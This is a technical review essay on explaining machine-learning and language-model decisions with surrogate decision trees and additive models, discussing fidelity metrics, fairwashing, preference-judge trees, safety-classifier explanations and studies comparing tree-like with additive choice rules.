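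Across four open language models and four datasets, ProtoSurE's answers matched the language model's on an average of 89.6% of texts. Agreement varied considerably, from 98.4% for Llama-3.1-8B on hotel reviews to only 70.2% for Llama-3.2-3B on sorting encyclopedia entries into four categories. ProtoSurE needs few examples. On the hotel reviews, 128 were enough for 96.5% agreement with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 98.4% for 1,024.

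ProtoSurE also uses hints about which words mattered to the language model, obtained by tracing influence through the model's attention layers. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, removing these hints lowered average agreement only from 91.9% to 91.1%. A surrogate can therefore copy most of a model's answers with almost no information about which words the model used.

Besides measuring agreement, Wei and colleagues deleted the sentences that ProtoSurE rates as important and measured the effect on the language model. ProtoSurE did better on average than the methods they compared it with, but some of the effects were small. Deleting the sentence rated most important changed the verdict of GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, in 19.7% of hotel reviews, compared with 18.8% for SHAP. These tests concern which inputs the model depends on, so they cannot show that it compares sentences with prototypes.

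### What high fidelity can hide

Fidelity is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a model approves 90 of 100 loan applications. A tree with one leaf, which always says "approve", has a fidelity of 0.90 without asking a single question. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the tree and the model would agree if each kept its approval rate but their verdicts were unrelated. For the one-leaf tree this is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so κ = 0. A second tree approves 85 of the model's 90 approvals and rejects 5 of its 10 rejections. Like the model, it approves 90 applicants in total, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ = (0.9 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

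| Tree | Agrees on model's 90 approvals | Agrees on model's 10 rejections | Fidelity | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leaf | 90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| With splits | 85 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

An F1 score solves the problem only if the rare verdict counts as positive. If "approve" is positive, the one-leaf tree scores 0.95.

Accuracy can also inflate fidelity. If there are only two possible answers and both the network and the tree are usually right, they must usually agree. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) trained small networks on four datasets and compared several ways of explaining them, including a simplified TREPAN that used only the training data and generated no new cases. On a task of judging whether cars are acceptable, the network was right 96.2% of the time and the TREPAN tree 96.0%. At least one of them could be wrong on at most 3.8% + 4.0% = 7.8% of cases, so fidelity had to be at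 least 92.2%. Measured fidelity was 95.1%.

Lal and Mithal also fitted an ordinary tree to the correct answers, without using the network. On the cars task, its fidelity to the network was 93.1%, two points lower than the TREPAN tree's. On a task about nursery admissions, both trees scored 98.4%. The ordinary tree predicts the network well but cannot explain it, because the tree would have been the same if the network had learned something else or had never been trained. An explanation of a decision has to depend on how the decision-maker works, and a fidelity score cannot establish that it does.

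The difference becomes clearer when the network is wrong, because the correct answer no longer helps the tree to match it.

| Task | TREPAN fidelity, all test cases | TREPAN fidelity, network's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.949 | 0.855 |
| Use of contraception | 0.936 | 0.904 |
| Nursery admission | 0.984 | 0.875 |
| Acceptability of cars | 0.951 | 0.385 |

The figure for cars is imprecise because the published fractions are consistent with only 13 errors, of which the tree matched 5. But as Lal and Mithal point out, people often use explanations to find out why a model makes mistakes, so the errors are the most interesting cases. Lal and Mithal took no new samples near the errors, so the full TREPAN algorithm might have done better.

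High fidelity on a test set is also weak evidence about inputs unlike those in the test. If a tree agrees with a model on all of 300 randomly chosen loan applications, we can be 95% confident that the two disagree on less than about 1% of applications of the same kind. But those disagreements may be concentrated in one group. If business owners make up 1% of applicants and the tree disagrees with the model on all of them and no one else, its fidelity is 0.99 at the main office and zero at a new branch that lends only to business owners. Such shifts are normal for language models, because users can give them almost any text.

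Finally, trees with the same fidelity can contradict each other. Two trees that each match a model on 95% of inputs can disagree with each other on up to 10% if their errors fall on different inputs. The fidelity score gives a researcher no reason to publish one rather than the other.

### Rudin's objection

In the paper that disputes ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, Rudin makes a general argument against explaining one model with another. If the explanation matched the original model on every input, nobody would need the original, and if it doesn't, it is wrong about some inputs. A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.9 explains a verdict the model didn't give in one case out of ten, and a person who sees only the surrogate can't tell which cases those are. Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions people should use a model they can understand in the first place.

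The first half of the argument applies only to verdicts, because exact conversions are often too long to read. Lal and Mithal's own exact method, NN2Rules, needed 12,802 rules for the income task, though the network had only nine hidden neurons. People might reasonably want a shorter account that is sometimes wrong, as long as they know where.

A rejected applicant wants to know why the bank's model rejected her. The tree's average agreement with the model on other applicants does not show whether it gives the right reason in her case.

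Rudin's remedy is practical for some narrow tasks. A bank could extract a tree and use it to make loan decisions. The tree would then be the decision rule, so its faithfulness to another model would no longer matter. On Craven and Shavlik's four tasks, the extracted trees were between 1.4 and 3.0 percentage points less accurate than the networks. For open-ended work such as writing or programming, no readable model comes close to replacing a language model.

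### Fairwashing

A company could also mislead people deliberately by presenting a fair-looking surrogate as the explanation of an unfair model, as Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) describe in *Fairwashing*. Their method searches many short lists of rules for ones that closely match the model's verdicts but treat groups more equally than the model does.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 have high incomes. Its model rejects everyone without a high income, and also rejects 50 high-income applicants because they belong to an ethnic minority. The bank then publishes a tree with one split, "approve if income is high". The tree matches the model's decisions for 950 applicants, so its fidelity is 0.95, but it doesn't mention ethnicity and misses all 50 cases of discrimination.

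An auditor who calculated fidelity for high earners in the minority alone would get zero and discover the problem. She would need the model's decisions as well as the tree, and she would have to know which group to check. An honest researcher could also produce the same tree by asking for the best tree with a single split.

### Limited uses

The best defence of surrogates is that they can suggest problems to look for in the model itself. The tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from the diabetes forest classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they also had a fungal nail infection or one of several other unrelated diagnoses. A physician knew of no link between these conditions and diabetes, but suggested that such patients had probably seen a doctor in the past year and received advice that lowered their risk.

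Bastani and colleagues then checked the forest and the data and found the effect in both. The effect matters because high-risk patients who had not yet developed diabetes might lose preventive care if the forest labelled them low risk. For this discovery, the tree only had to point to the right group of patients, and the evidence came from the forest and the data.

A ranking of features by overall importance would have missed the effect, because none of the features in that branch was among the forest's top 40. Abdominal pain, for example, had a slight positive correlation with high risk across all patients (0.008) but a negative one among patients over 50 with high cholesterol (−0.098). The tree revealed this interaction because a path can single out a subgroup.

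Bastani and colleagues also showed the tree to 46 graduate students and asked them questions about its predictions and about the effects of changes such as giving up smoking. The tree's answers matched the forest's on the four questions that the researchers could check. This supports using the tree for those four questions, but each new question requires another check against the forest.

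## Trees fitted to language models' preferences

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two responses is better. In January 2025, Li published *Interpreting Language Model Preferences Through the Lens of Decision Trees* on the website of RLHFlow, a group that shares open-source tools for training models on human feedback. Li fits a tree to each judge's choices and treats the trees as descriptions of how language models decide.

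### One tree for each judge

Li took 2,448 pairs of responses from the public dataset HelpSteer2-Preference. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and people had rated each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness is an overall rating. Correctness covers facts and errors, coherence covers clarity and consistency, and complexity is the expertise needed to write the response. Verbosity is the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asks for. Li then had each of 34 language models pick the better response in every pair, with no option to call a tie.

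The trees' features are the differences between the two responses' ratings. If people rated helpfulness at 4 for response 1 and at 2 for response 2, the difference is 2. Each split tests whether one of the five differences exceeds a threshold, and each leaf holds the share of pairs in which the judge preferred response 1. Li fitted one tree to the human annotators' choices and one to each model's choices, all with a maximum depth of 3.

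To choose a split, the algorithm minimises the log loss, summed over the two groups that the split creates. For a group of n pairs, the loss is

−n [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the share in which the judge preferred response 1. Suppose a judge preferred response 1 in 50 of 100 pairs, which gives a loss of 69.3. Splitting on helpfulness produces two groups of 50, with 40 such choices in one and 10 in the other, and the loss falls to 50.0. Splitting on correctness produces groups with 39 and 11, for a loss of 52.7. The tree therefore splits on helpfulness.

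The trees for people and for GPT-4o both had helpfulness at the root, correctness on the second level and coherence on the third. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, had verbosity at the root and correctness further down.

Li also refitted each tree on 100 reshuffled versions of the data and averaged each feature's importance. For the models that agreed most with people, such as Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, helpfulness was the most important feature and correctness the second. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B relied heavily on verbosity and little on helpfulness, which Li interprets as a systematic bias towards longer responses.

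### Choices that depend on the order

Language models often favour a response because of its position in the prompt. Li therefore showed each model every pair of responses in both orders and kept its preference only if it picked the same response both times. Choosing at random would give a consistent preference on half the pairs, but 13 of the 34 models were consistent on less than 50%, and five on less than 10%. Li excluded models below 20%. The most consistent model was below 80%, but Li points out that a model may well be inconsistent when forced to choose between two equally good responses.

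This filter keeps position bias out of the trees, so they cannot explain choices that depend on position. Suppose a model is consistent on 30% of pairs, which is enough to stay in the study. On the other 70%, it picks the same position in both orders, so a tree that ignores position can match only one of its two answers. Across all the model's answers, the tree's fidelity cannot exceed 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65, however many splits it has. For a model that is consistent on 80% of pairs, the maximum is 0.90.

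The filter also leaves a different set of pairs for each model. For a model with 30% consistency, it keeps about 730 of the 2,448 pairs, probably those where one response is clearly better. Two models may therefore have different trees partly because the trees were fitted to different pairs.

### Whether the trees show a decision process

Li writes that decision trees "show exactly how different factors combine to produce preference judgments". But the factors in these trees are human ratings, which the models never saw. A split on helpfulness shows that a model's choices follow people's opinions about helpfulness, not that the model computes anything like a helpfulness score.

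The result for the human tree is also close to circular. People usually prefer the response they rate as more helpful overall, so helpfulness would be at the root regardless of what made the response helpful. GPT-4o often agrees with people, and trees fitted to similar choices with the same features tend to look alike. Li says the similarity of the trees explains the high agreement, but the explanation could equally run the other way.

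The verbosity finding is more informative because it shows a difference between a model and people, but it has at least two possible explanations. Llama-3.1-8B may strongly prefer detail, as Li suggests. Or it may be bad at recognising errors, so that its choices depend little on correctness and even a mild preference for detail puts verbosity at the root of the tree. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could add detail to a response without changing its correctness and measure how often the model's choice changes.

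The order of the splits is also fragile. In the example with 100 pairs, the log loss for helpfulness was 2.7 points lower than for correctness. If the judge had chosen differently on two pairs where the more helpful response was the less correct one, correctness could have had the lower loss and become the root. Such near-ties are likely when attributes overlap, as helpfulness and correctness do, because a response full of errors is seldom helpful. Li's 100 refitted trees could show how often the root changes, but averaging their feature importance hides this.

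The same problem can arise with other surrogates. When Freedman and Toni replaced their additive formula with a lookup table over the same attributes, their main results barely changed, but the attribute identified as driving a choice often differed between the table and the formula.

Five attributes may also be too few. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* takes the features from the text of the responses instead of fixing them in advance. In that study, five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal in each of six datasets of human preferences. One concept was whether a response has several paragraphs with headers. None of Li's attributes covers layout, so if a model preferred headers, that preference could appear in the tree only as splits on attributes that correlate with headers.

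The text of Li's post does not report the trees' fidelity on pairs held out from fitting. Li used a validation set to choose the depth and reports only that depth 3 balances "interpretability and predictive accuracy". Li also promised a technical report "soon", but in late December 2025 RLHFlow's website listed no report and still showed the January post as its newest. No replication appears to have supplied the missing figure since.

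*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026), a study of a language model that grades essays, instead requires a surrogate to have high fidelity before it is interpreted. Its best surrogate, a random forest, reproduced between 81% and 95% of the variation in the model's scores, depending on the condition. Simpler, more readable summaries of the features reproduced less. A depth-3 tree is also simpler than a random forest, so its fidelity needs measuring before anyone interprets its root.

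High fidelity to a model's choices would still not establish how the model makes them. In *Pando* (2026), researchers fine-tuned language models on decision rules taken from trees of depth 1 to 4. They knew the correct tree in every case, but they explicitly do not claim that the models encode their rules as trees.

### Trees for medical and safety decisions

In *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment recommendations*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 to recommend a treatment for each of 13,614 Korean patients with liver cancer. Each chatbot's recommendations matched the treatments the patients had received in only 27% to 33% of cases. Yang and colleagues then fitted one decision tree to the doctors' treatment choices and one to each chatbot's recommendations.

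Cancer stage was the most important feature in all four trees. In the doctors' tree, the next most important features were platelet count and a measure of blood clotting, which Yang and colleagues take as signs of liver function. In the chatbots' trees, the size and number of tumours and their spread into the portal vein mattered more.

The patient records support this contrast. Among early-stage patients, those whose treatment differed from ChatGPT's recommendation had poorer liver function, which suggests that doctors avoided operating on patients with weak livers while ChatGPT followed the guidelines. As with the diabetes forest, the tree pointed to a pattern researchers could check elsewhere.

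It is less clear what the trees show about how the chatbots decide. The prompts told the chatbots to follow treatment guidelines organised around cancer stage, so stage might rank as the most important feature for any system that followed instructions. The chatbots also received the patients' data as a table and had to fill in a column of treatments. A chatbot might have done this by writing a short program, in which case the tree would describe the program. The main results include each feature's importance but not the trees' fidelity.

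Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, fitted linear regressions instead of trees. They asked three language models to estimate the risk of heart disease for 20,000 simulated patients, then tested the regressions on real people. The regression for GPT-4 ranked people's risk slightly better than a standard medical formula did, but this comparison measures the regression's accuracy, not its fidelity to GPT-4.

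In a second experiment, on kidney function, GPT-4's average estimate was 111.7 and its surrogate's was 111.0. Although these averages were close, the language models' answers clustered around particular values, while the surrogates' were spread smoothly.

Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) report fidelity for trees in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*. They studied Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, two language models that label text as harmful or harmless. One method they tested, GELPE, finds the words that mattered most to individual verdicts and fits a decision tree to those words.

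| Dataset | Fidelity to Granite Guardian | Fidelity to LlamaGuard | F1 score for LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.08 |

The same method scored 0.99 for one judge and 0.22 for the other on the same dataset, so a good result for one language model is weak evidence of a good result for another. The F1 scores also show the problem of unequal verdicts. On BeaverTails, a fidelity of 0.73 and an F1 score of 0.16 imply that the tree and LlamaGuard disagreed on 27% of texts and both called a text harmful in only about 3% of cases, so most of the tree's fidelity comes from texts that both called harmless.

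Single words are a poor basis for these verdicts. For example, "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" contains a dangerous word but is about a video game. Gajcin and colleagues' own method, GloVE, uses rules about concepts, such as "harmful because of a request for weapons, despite the context of a game". For Granite Guardian, these rules had higher fidelity than the trees on six of the seven datasets and tied on the other. The results for LlamaGuard were mixed.

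Neither kind of explanation helped people much. Eighteen employees tried to predict a judge's verdicts on ten prompts. Those who had seen GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who had seen GELPE's explanation.

### A reward model with a tree at the end

Li also built a reward model in which a tree makes the decision. Reward models stand in for human judges while developers train a chatbot. Li took an existing reward model with 27 billion parameters and retrained only its last layer to predict the five HelpSteer2 ratings for any response. To compare two responses, the system predicts the ratings of both, subtracts one set from the other and passes the differences to a depth-3 tree fitted to human preferences.

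In January 2025, this system scored 95.4 on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response. That was the highest score in the table Li published. The original reward model scored 94.3, but the comparison doesn't isolate the tree's effect, because Li had also trained the new system on the HelpSteer2 ratings.

Unlike a surrogate, the tree itself produces the verdict, so its fidelity is 1 for every pair, including pairs unlike any in the training data. A change to a response that leaves all five predicted ratings the same cannot affect the verdict.

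But the tree explains only what happens after a network has produced the ratings. At its root, the tree distinguishes between responses whose predicted helpfulness differs by as little as 0.03, although people rated helpfulness in whole numbers from 0 to 4. Suppose the network predicts 3.05 for one response and 3.00 for another, and the tree picks the first. The path shows that the first response is more helpful. If the network gave it the extra 0.05 for using bullet points, the bullet points decided the outcome, but the path doesn't show that. "Helpfulness" in this tree is a number the network learned to predict, and it may depend on anything in the text.

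Li built a second reward model on Llama-3.1-8B, and its tree, fitted to people's preferences, has helpfulness at the root. The tree fitted to Llama-3.1-8B's own preferences as a judge has verbosity at the root. A tree's root therefore depends on the preferences used to fit it and is not a fixed property of the underlying network.

### A tree of plain-language questions

In *ACT* (Agentic Classification Tree), by Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), each split is a yes/no question in ordinary English. A language model reads the text and answers the question, so nobody has to choose features in advance.

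The algorithm generates the question at each node, starting with a generic one about whether the text belongs to the "positive class". The language model answers this question for every training text that reaches the node. The algorithm then prompts a language model to identify what distinguishes some of the texts that the question sorted correctly from some that it sorted incorrectly, and the question is rewritten to reflect those differences. After 5 to 20 rounds, the algorithm keeps the question that leaves the classes least mixed.

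One worked example separates tuberculosis from allergic sinusitis. The generic question left a mixture of 0.495, where 0.5 means no separation. A question about severe symptoms "such as coughing blood, weight loss, or high fever" reduced it to 0.470, and one about coughing up blood alone reduced it to 0.468. A mixture of 0.468 is equivalent to two equal branches that are each about 63% one disease and 37% the other, so the tree needs further questions.

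Grari and colleagues tested ACT with four small language models on five tasks. The table compares the average accuracy of ACT's best setting with that of three alternatives: a tree that splits on word frequencies, a single prompt improved through similar feedback, and BERT, an older language model trained directly on each task.

| Task | ACT | Word-frequency tree | Single prompt | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
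| Tuberculosis or sinusitis | 72.8% | 78.8% | 64.4% | 90.3% |
| Spam | 99.0% | 92.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Attempts to bypass safety rules | 93.4% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 98.4% |
| Customers leaving a bank | 65.2% | 63.2% | 53.4% | 71.7% |
| Film reviews | 95.1% | 66.8% | 94.7% | 90.2% |

ACT did better than the single prompt on every task, but the word-frequency tree did better than ACT on diagnosis. Stronger language models narrow that gap, and ACT reached 82.3% with GPT-4.1 Mini. Even accurate word-frequency trees are hard to interpret, because they may split on words such as "our" and "any".

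In some ACT trees, the first question settles most cases. On the spam task, the best setting allowed up to three questions per email but used only 1.14 on average. These questions averaged 123 characters, and one question may combine several conditions with "and" or "or". The tree does not show how the language model weighs those conditions.

In Grari and colleagues' system, the same sequence of answers always produces the same verdict, whatever else the text contains. Their claim that the tree "aligns the model's internal reasoning with its observable decision process" is therefore true of how the answers are combined, but not of how the language model arrives at each one. That step remains hidden, and they acknowledge that the model may still hallucinate or answer inconsistently.

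Suppose a patient writes, "My father used to cough up blood, but I only have a runny nose." The language model might answer "yes" to the question about blood and send the patient towards a diagnosis of tuberculosis. The path would faithfully record the questions and answers but still contain a false statement about the patient. Longer paths are more likely to contain such errors. If each answer is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a path of three questions is free of errors only about 86% of the time.

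Grari and colleagues also compared the seven symptoms in their trees with those in medical sources and found that five, including fever and weight loss, appeared in both. This overlap makes the questions plausible to a doctor, but it is not evidence that the language model answers them for the right reasons.

ACT has an advantage over Li's reward model because people can check its intermediate answers. A doctor who reads the letter can see that the patient has not coughed up blood and overrule that step. There is no comparable way to check whether a response's predicted helpfulness should have been 3.05 or 3.00.

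## Changing the inputs to compare trees with additive models

An additive model can match many of a tree's predictions, so comparing the two requires cases where their predictions differ. Because ordinary records may contain few such cases, researchers construct the options themselves, vary the attributes and observe which choices change.

### How a weighted sum can imitate a tree

Psychologists have had the same dispute about people. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes three standard rules for choosing between two options. Take-the-best checks attributes one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first one on which the options differ. Someone comparing two loans this way might check the interest rates first and look at the fees only if the rates are equal. Tallying counts the attributes on which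 each option is better. The weighted additive rule is an additive model, so several small advantages can make up for one large disadvantage.

Take-the-best is a decision tree because lower-ranked attributes matter only when higher-ranked ones tie. A variant called the lexicographic semiorder also counts small differences as ties. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) uses this variant to generate artificial choices, where an attribute decides the outcome only if the options differ on it by more than 0.2.

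A weighted sum can reproduce the choices of take-the-best exactly. Suppose there are four attributes, each with three levels, so one option can lead the other by at most two steps on any attribute. With weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1, one step on the top attribute is worth 27, while the other three can contribute at most 2 × (9 + 3 + 1) = 26. The top attribute therefore decides the choice unless it is tied, in which case the next attribute decides, and so on down the list. A good additive fit doesn't rule out take-the-best, so the weights need checking too.

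The distinction between trees and additive models matters to economists, who use additive weights to put a price on a feature. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) does this for a language model's choices. Such a price is valid only if a discount can make up for a missing feature, which is false for a model that ranks the feature first and decides without considering price.

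### An additive formula against a lookup table

Freedman and Toni created 400 training problems and 100 test problems for each of three themes: drugs, policies and software. Each problem offers two options rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and each option is better on at least one attribute. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in a "thinking" and a "non-thinking" setting. They showed the models every problem in four versions, which varied the order of the attributes and the position of the options, and asked for three answers to each version.

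Suppose that, for one model, the weights for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability are 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5. Drug A is two steps better on efficacy, one step worse on adherence, one step worse on safety and equal on durability. With no preference for either position, the additive formula gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.2 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = 1.1

so p is 0.75, and the model should pick A in about three answers out of four.

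The left-hand side suits language models well. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model answers with a single token, its choice rule has exactly this logistic form, because the model converts the possible tokens' scores into probabilities in the same way. This is true whatever produces the scores, so it doesn't imply that each score is a sum over attributes.

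Freedman and Toni therefore compared the additive formula with two more flexible models. The relaxed additive model gives one-step and two-step advantages separate values, so two steps need not be worth twice as much as one. The lookup table has a separate probability for each cell, their term for a combination of the four differences. They also tried two rules with no fitted weights, including tallying.

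| Model of the choices | Held-out choices predicted | Held-out loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Tallying | 63.4% | not reported |
| Equal weights | 69.2% | not reported |
| Additive | 80.39% | 1.2068 |
| Relaxed additive | 80.45% | 1.1951 |
| Lookup table | 80.56% | 1.2035 |

A tree that splits on these differences must give the same answer to every problem in a cell, so the lookup table could express any such tree. The table predicted only about 50 more of the 28,800 test answers than the additive formula, and its loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was slightly worse than the relaxed additive model's. This suggests that a tree would improve little on the additive models here.

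The additive formula also left little to explain. Across the versions and repetitions of one problem, two answers agreed only 73.3% of the time. If a model gives its more common answer 84% of the time, two answers agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. A rule that ignores how the options are presented could therefore match at most about 84% of answers, and the additive formula matches 80%.

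The lookup table is a weaker test than it appears, because the data are sparse. Four differences with five possible values each make 5⁴ = 625 cells. Requiring each option to be better on something leaves 464, and the 400 training problems are spread unevenly over these. For cells with little data, the table relies on the relaxed additive model:

p = (k + λp₀) / (n + λ)

Here n is the number of training answers in the cell, k is how many of them chose A, p₀ is the relaxed additive model's prediction, and λ is the weight the table gives that prediction. Suppose a cell has six answers, all from one problem and all for A, and the additive prediction is 0.6. With λ = 10, the table's estimate is (6 + 6) / 16 = 0.75. In an empty cell, the estimate is the additive prediction. A tree with only a few splits would pool answers from many cells, so it might detect a pattern that the table misses.

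The cells also omit absolute levels. "Medium safety against low" and "high safety against medium" are both a difference of one step. A language model that rejected every drug with low safety would treat these cases differently, but no model fitted to differences alone could show that.

The fitted weights are evidence against take-the-best with a fixed order, which would require the top attribute to have more than two-thirds of the total weight. In Qwen3-14B's choices between policies, effectiveness had 40%, compliance 22%, safety 22% and ease of implementation 16%, so two steps of compliance outweighed one step of effectiveness. In Ministral-3-14B's choices between software, the top attribute had 38%. A model that used take-the-best but changed the order from one answer to the next could still produce averages like these.

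### Removing the attribute that matters

The additive formula also identifies a main attribute for each choice, the one that contributes most towards the predicted option (efficacy in the example above). This attribute matched the one that the model named 61% of the time overall, with agreement ranging from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini on policies. The thinking setting raised agreement for the GPT-5 and Qwen models on every theme and lowered it for Ministral on every theme.

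Some of the disagreement comes from cases where the two largest contributions were close in size. When Freedman and Toni sorted cases by the gap between these contributions, the named attribute differed from the inferred one in 42.0% of the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11.0% of the quarter with the largest. When an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, replaced durability, the models named it in at most 0.3% of answers, so they were not naming attributes at random.

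To see which attribute affected the choice more, Freedman and Toni removed attributes from the prompt or set both options to "medium". They did this for three combinations of model and theme and found 314 cases where the named and inferred attributes differed.

| Change to the prompt | Choice changed after altering the inferred attribute | Choice changed after altering the named attribute |
|---|---|---|
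| Attribute removed | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Both options set to "medium" | 59.6% | 30.6% |

The formula was thus better than the models' reports at identifying an attribute the choice depended on. The comparison somewhat favours the formula, because the attribute inferred from it here is the one that most supports the chosen option. A model may name an attribute on which the options tie, and altering that attribute is less likely to reverse the choice. Some choices would also have changed even if no attribute had been altered, because the models often give different answers when asked the same problem again.

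These interventions support the claim that the formula and the model depend on the same inputs, but they do not distinguish an additive model from a tree. If both drugs in the example have medium efficacy, the additive total falls from 1.1 to −1.3 and the probability of choosing A drops to 21%. Take-the-best, which compares efficacy first and then safety, also switches to B.

### Ratings, prices and moral acts

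No published study appears to have fitted take-the-best and a weighted sum to the same language model's choices and compared them on new cases. The closest evidence for a hierarchy comes from *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which had 17 models choose between two products in a simulated online shop. When ratings could differ, Llama 4 Maverick was 30.2 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it was cheaper. When the two ratings were equal, the effect of price rose to 93.2 points. Cherep and colleagues infer that the models use "hierarchical decision rules", with price as the main criterion once ratings tie.

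An additive model produces nearly the same jump. Suppose a better rating adds 4 to the log-odds of choosing a product and a lower price adds 3. With equal ratings, the total is 3 and the cheaper product wins 95% of the time, a price effect of 91 points. With unequal ratings, suppose the cheaper product has the better rating in half the pairs. It wins 99.9% of those (a total of 7) but only 27% of the others (a total of −1). It wins 63% on average, a price effect of 27 points. The weights are the same in both cases, but price has less effect when ratings differ because the better rating is enough to decide many of the choices.

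Under a strict rule of "rating first, then price", the model would also choose the higher-rated product nearly every time. For Llama 4 Maverick, the effect of a higher rating was only 64.7 points, although the model might have treated small gaps in ratings as ties. Cherep and colleagues selected new pairs of products for the equal-rating condition, so the two price effects come from different products.

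Their results with user profiles are better evidence of interaction. When the prompt said that the user highly valued expert recommendations, six models followed a recommendation almost every time, and ratings and prices mostly stopped mattering. When it said that the user distrusted experts, the recommendation had almost no effect. The recommendation's effect therefore depended on the profile, as it would in a tree with the profile at its root.

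A study of moral judgments shows that a good overall fit doesn't establish how a model combines attributes. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models which of two people was morally better. They used the Elo scale from chess to rate 229 single acts, then 160 imaginary people who had each performed two acts. The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of people. But every model ranked someone with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above someone with two minor virtues, even though the sums were nearly equal. The average gap was 35 points, which on the usual Elo scale means a 55% chance of winning a comparison.

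Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rule is not additive. They show that even a curved function of the summed ratings cannot explain the result. However, a different additive rule can explain it if extreme acts are worth more than their separate ratings suggest. Suppose an extreme virtue is worth 10, a minor virtue 3, a minor wrong −3 and an extreme wrong −10. An extreme virtue with a minor wrong then totals 7, and two minor virtues total 6. The same values reproduce their finding that two minor wrongs (−6) rank above an extreme wrong with a minor virtue (−7). To establish an interaction, they would need to show that the effect of replacing a minor virtue with an extreme one depends on the person's other act.

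Other studies test for interactions more directly. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), language models acted as jurors. Emotional appeal, remorse and a good match between defendant and juror reinforced one another in making the outcome less severe, though the regression coefficients are not independent causal effects. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested a psychological theory in which cues from the context change how much each feature matters. The cues substantially shifted the choices of all 12 models, but sensitivity to features changed as predicted in only a quarter of the combinations of model and cue. Interactions thus occur in some settings but not in every choice.

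### Linear nearby, tree-like overall

Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, look for additive structure around a single input. They ask a language model how likely a film review is to be positive, which factors explain its answer and how important each factor is. After ten requests, they have the model condense its 50 factors into five. They then change the five importance weights slightly, return them to the model with the same review, and ask for a new probability. Repeating this 50 times gives enough data to fit

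p = β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + β₃w₃ + β₄w₄ + β₅w₅

where each w is a stated weight. If β₁ is 0.3, raising the first weight by 0.1 raises the reported probability by 0.03.

Across four models and three tasks, these linear formulas explained on average between 16% and 42% of the variation in the probabilities. Chen and colleagues attribute the low figures mainly to cases where the model is nearly certain, because changing the weights then hardly moves its answer and leaves little variation for the formula to explain. For GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews, the formulas explained 58.5% of the variation at probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, but 38.6% nearer the extremes.

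They also used the Harvey–Collier test, which checks whether new points fall systematically to one side of a line fitted to the earlier ones. The test did not reject linearity for 466 of 529 formulas. After excluding 34 formulas that explained no variation, about 6% of the rest failed, which is close to the 5% false-alarm rate of a conventional test. But with about 50 noisy points per formula, the test could easily miss a bend.

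The method also reduces the chance of finding one. Chen and colleagues choose the size of the changes, δ, to minimise an estimate of the error:

error(δ) = ‖H‖²δ⁴ / 36 + σ² / (nδᵈ)

H measures curvature, σ² is the noise, n is the number of changes tried and d is the number of factors. Curvature is a problem when the changes are large, and noise when they are small. Chen and colleagues discard changes larger than the best δ, and these are the most likely to reveal a bend or a jump.

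Chen and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each text to alter the emphasis on its factors. For film reviews, the linear formula predicted GPT-4.1-mini's new probabilities from the weights that the model reported for the rewritten text. Its mean squared error was 0.030, compared with 0.120 for a constant prediction. This shows that the model's stated weights and probabilities are fairly consistent with each other. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the factors are the mechanism behind the decision.

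Even perfect local linearity would be compatible with a tree. Suppose a bank's model gives every applicant who earns 40,000 or less a 10% chance of approval. Above that income, the chance is 90% minus two percentage points for every 1,000 of debt. For an applicant who earns 60,000 and owes 10,000, the chance varies exactly linearly when both figures change by up to 10%. For one who earns 30,000, debt has no effect and the chance stays at 10%, which is also linear. The model is linear around both applicants, although the whole function is a tree with income at the root.

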